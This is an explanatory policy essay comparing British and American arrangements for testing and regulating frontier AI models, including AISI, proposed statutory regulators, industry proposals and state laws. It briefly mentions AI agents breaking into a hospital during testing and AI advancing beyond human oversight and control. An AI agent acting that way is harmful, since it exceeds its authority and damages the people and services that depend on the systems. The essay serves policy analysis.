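If *F* is £2 million, *p* × *L* is £5 million and *K* is £10 million, the developer will cooperate only if *W* is below £7 million. The US government can do far more than £7 million of damage to an American company, as it showed when it restricted Fable 5. The White House reportedly only made a request, but a company that wants good relations with it might treat one much like an order.

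Parliament could raise *K* by requiring developers to have a model tested before selling it in Britain. A developer might then launch late in Britain, or not at all, leaving British hospitals and banks without the model. The Commons committee acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A statutory power would be more useful when a developer is reluctant to be tested for reasons of its own, such as fear of embarrassing results.

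Relying on developers' agreement also gives them some control over what the public learns. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, does not include Anthropic's reasons. Security concerns may have justified some of the redactions, but without a regulator, the public has to trust that the company removed only what was dangerous.

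Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to make AISI less dependent on early access. They would have it support British AI-testing firms by maintaining Inspect as a common tool and helping to define what the government should require of testers. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met those requirements. This might help sector regulators. A hospital could hire a certified firm to examine the triage product, so the medical regulator wouldn't need its own team of model specialists.

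It would also take AISI beyond its present remit, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept. Premise (5) is a reason for caution, because ministers can easily count the firms AISI helps and might gradually reward that work more than finding dangerous capabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and advise AISI not to fund research or lead the public sector's adoption of AI.

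### Two committees want a regulator

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Many of AI's threats to human rights are context harms, such as discrimination and intrusive surveillance. A single regulator is appealing because someone who suspects that an algorithm has treated her unfairly may not know whether to complain to the data protection regulator or the equality regulator. But like any general AI agency, it would have to share responsibility for discrimination and privacy law with the existing regulators or leave those subjects to them.

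Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed something closer to a model regulator. Its report identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of powers to access models or stop their release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

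The committee would divide the work in three. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

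This is close to Ritchie's plan to keep AISI separate from the body that punishes developers. The committee also wants its safeguards to apply while a company is developing a system, which addresses a problem the EU has not solved. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have argued that its July tests came too early for the law to cover them.

Some of the evidence for a regulator came from the developers. They told MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the committee found that they use different thresholds for what is unsafe and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressure and contract terms that discourage staff from raising concerns. No test of Model M could reveal these conditions.

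This body could become much bigger because the committee would require a new assessment when a system's capabilities, safeguards or *use* change in an important way, as well as putting duties on developers of "designated high-risk systems". If a hospital began to use Model M for triage, that might count as such a change. A regulator of models would then have to judge a medical product or pass the case to someone who could. The bill would need to settle who decides, perhaps by having the new regulator notify the medical one and leave the decision to it.

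### Ministers' answers

The government has not accepted these proposals. In October 2026, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described it as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan, by then the AI minister, promised that month to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control.

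Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that the announcement had "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even a requirement to report serious incidents was only under consideration, and she added that it might apply only to the victims (operators of essential services), not to AI companies.

On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point. The directors of the AI Security Institute had written to him that the institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The letter also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more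 capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes the G20 countries will sign in Manchester in November 2027. Under these principles, people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, and developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and Burnham told MPs that these experts might be embedded inside the companies. The public should also be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. Three of the principles concern the model layer, and putting them into practice would take much the same powers that the Commons committee wants for its regulator.

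None of the domestic measures lets anyone compel a developer to do anything. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and promised that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

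The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, has the most legal force of these measures. It tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall on the organisations that are attacked. If a developer's agent broke into a British hospital during a test, the hospital would have to report it within 24 hours, but the bill, as the government describes it, would not require the developer to do so.

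Strengthening defences first is reasonable, since restricting a few developers protects a hospital only until open models catch up. Burnham also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators hadn't established who they were. The bill doesn't yet settle whether it covers government departments, but ministers have promised an amendment committing them to review this.

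But a defender can only react to abilities that already exist. On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. No British authority could have ordered that delay, and none can check how the company uses the time.

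### American agencies and the power they lack

American sector agencies have broad powers over products that use AI. The FDA can require evidence before a company sells the triage product. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can investigate an employer whose screening tool discriminates, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. The FTC can therefore act directly against Model M's developer if the company misleads people about the public assistant, but it can't require the developer to get approval before releasing a model.

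The effect of sector regulators' powers also depends on whether the government wants to use them. President Trump's instruction to give low priority to discrimination cases based on statistics left employment law in place, but made a regulator less likely to bring a case over a biased hiring test. A model regulator wouldn't fill that gap, because it wouldn't know whether an employer had a good reason for using the test.

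The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models by agreement with developers and can't block a release. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV calls AISI's American equivalent the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is presumably CAISI under a new name, since Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many official documents. The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

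A bigger budget is necessary mainly because it is hard to build the simulated network and employ people who can tell whether a score means anything. Running a test is cheap. At the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, $10 million would pay for nearly 60,000 runs.

The White House has resisted creating a new AI regulator. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June 2026, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", TechCentral reports. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A presidential order, such as the June 2026 order on testing frontier models, can direct federal agencies, but Congress normally has to pass a law to give an agency new powers over private companies.

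The federal government nevertheless has strong power over models. The Fable 5 restriction showed that export controls can make a developer withdraw a model within hours. Neither the AI Office nor AISI has done this. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned afterwards that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company it found inconvenient. So the United States already regulates models in emergencies, but it has no institution that has both published criteria for deciding when a model is dangerous and staff whose main job is to make that decision.

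### Plans from three AI companies

The heads of three leading AI companies published plans to create such an institution within five weeks of one another in June and July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that all three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify that companies meet them and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. All three would apply the rules only to the few most powerful models.

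Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body like FINRA. Developers would pay for it, the US government would oversee it, and independent technical experts would form a majority of its board. It would test models for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market, including foreign models and those with open weights. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

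Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a US-led international forum, and supported Hassabis's plan when it appeared. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models. In a later essay, published in November, he set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

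The main disagreement is over who can block a model's release. During the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer could release a model even if it disliked the test results. Hassabis thinks companies would take part because being tested would mark them as important. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, replied that under voluntary compliance the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He argued that international banking standards have worked because ignoring them carries real penalties.

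FINRA's authority comes from law rather than prestige. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. A broker expelled by FINRA generally can't stay in business. If Congress gave an AI standards body the same legal support, Hassabis's plan and Amodei's would both create a body that could keep a model off the market, and they would differ only in whether companies or taxpayers paid for it.

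Who pays for AI testing could affect the results. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares an industry-funded AI tester with credit-rating agencies, which earned fees from the companies whose debts they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this by having more public members than industry members on its board, but the balance can shift as public members acquire interests of their own. The article therefore proposes separating three jobs: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", providing the shared equipment that evaluators use, and doing the evaluations. AI companies could pay for the equipment but not the specifications, and evaluation would have its own structure and funding.

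That would protect the standards more than their application, because evaluators still have to decide whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's best performance. A developer could weaken a test without corrupting the standards by persuading a tester to stop after 10 million tokens instead of 100 million.

The article also argues that the public probably would not trust a body that examined only what companies and security agencies fear, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Under the two-layer argument, a model regulator can leave those subjects alone if other regulators are dealing with them. This is less reassuring in a country where the government has told agencies to bring fewer discrimination cases, and people there may reasonably want the new body to do more.

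Timing also limits what a 30-day test before release can do for sector regulators. The medical-software company won't have fine-tuned Model M yet, so there is no triage product to test. A release test might identify problems that the medical regulator should look for later, but this would help the regulator only if the standards body had a duty to report them. Testing before release also doesn't help much if a Chinese developer ignores the process and publishes its model's weights. TechCentral notes that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make such developers comply.

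Hassabis's plan influenced the government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Bloomberg reported three days after he published the plan that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

### An accord and a task force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies made voluntary commitments. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court as it stands.

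The promises could still have some legal effect, because the FTC has long treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice if it misled consumers. If a developer advertised that an outside auditor had approved Model M when no audit had taken place, the FTC might have a case. Its case would be much weaker if the audit was merely superficial, since the accord doesn't set a standard for what a good audit includes.

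Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He presented it as the next step after the accord, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Its other leaders are the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the office that manages the federal workforce. The force coordinates federal policy. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* explains that the government doesn't present it as a conventional regulator. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be, so the report would be due around 1 February 2027.

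The Force will also look at how companies report AI-related breaches and how the government could use its existing authorities to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). It might, for example, recommend that the FTC and CAISI share incident reports. But giving an agency a power that none now has would require legislation.

| Measure | Status | Could it stop a release? |
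|---|---|---|
| CAISI | In operation | No |
| Export controls | In operation | In practice, yes |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Due to report in early 2027 | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposed in July 2026 | Not at first |
| Amodei's federal agency | Proposed in June 2026 | Yes |

The Force has to keep America ahead in AI and also examine the dangers. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar pair of jobs, and Congress eventually separated them. Conflicting goals can do less damage in a task force that only gives advice than in a regulator, but the Force's report may affect whether a regulator is ever created. Britain has a similar problem. Burnham's Cabinet committee is meant to unlock AI's opportunities and manage the technology safely, and AISI belongs to a department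 that promotes AI.

One practical advantage of putting an intelligence chief in charge is that his staff can handle secret test results that most regulators aren't allowed to see. Putting him in charge also makes the government likely to pay most attention to hacking, weapons and China, which are largely matters for the model layer. The FTC's chairman is the only member whose agency regularly deals with consumer complaints.

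### An emergency office and a bank regulator

The federal government has relied on promises from frontier developers, but some states have imposed legal duties on them. California, New York and Illinois use similar language to define which companies face the strictest duties, but California and New York have assigned oversight to very different institutions.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. The emergency office prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, so it is used to planning for disasters that may be years away,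 but it has no history of evaluating models or questioning technology companies.

The office that receives reports is separate from the official who sues, an arrangement with some of the appeal of American aviation's confidential reporting system. But it protects developers less, because the law doesn't promise leniency to a company that reports its own mistakes.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It creates an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The department is used to examining companies and has enforced cybersecurity rules for financial firms since 2017. This experience is useful if the dangers of frontier AI come largely from how a company is run, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue. The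 department would still need people who can interpret capability evaluations and recognise flawed ones.

New York has thus put a model regulator inside a sector regulator, which is risky according to premise (5). Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that a superintendent under pressure will move good staff to complaints about banks and insurers. New York will be a fair test of this if somebody tracks the office's staff and budget. But a small team may gain more by learning from experienced bank examiners than it loses by competing with them for attention.

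Each state learns only what developers tell it. Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. State regulators license mortgage lenders and similar firms through one such platform, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, so they have experience sharing sensitive records across state lines. Narayan is particularly concerned about risks from models that companies use internally, where the public and most officials can't see them.

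After the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI for information. Alabama has no frontier AI law, but it might have learned earlier through a shared channel that developers were running powerful models with reduced safeguards. Such a channel would also let officials compare what a developer told New York with what it told California, and a contradiction could reveal more than either report alone.

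Sharing technical reports with more offices increases the risk of a leak, and many of those offices would have nobody who could interpret the reports. Sharing also can't make up for a weak duty to report incidents. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so the gap LawAI found in California's reporting rules might leave the state with no report to share after a similar incident.
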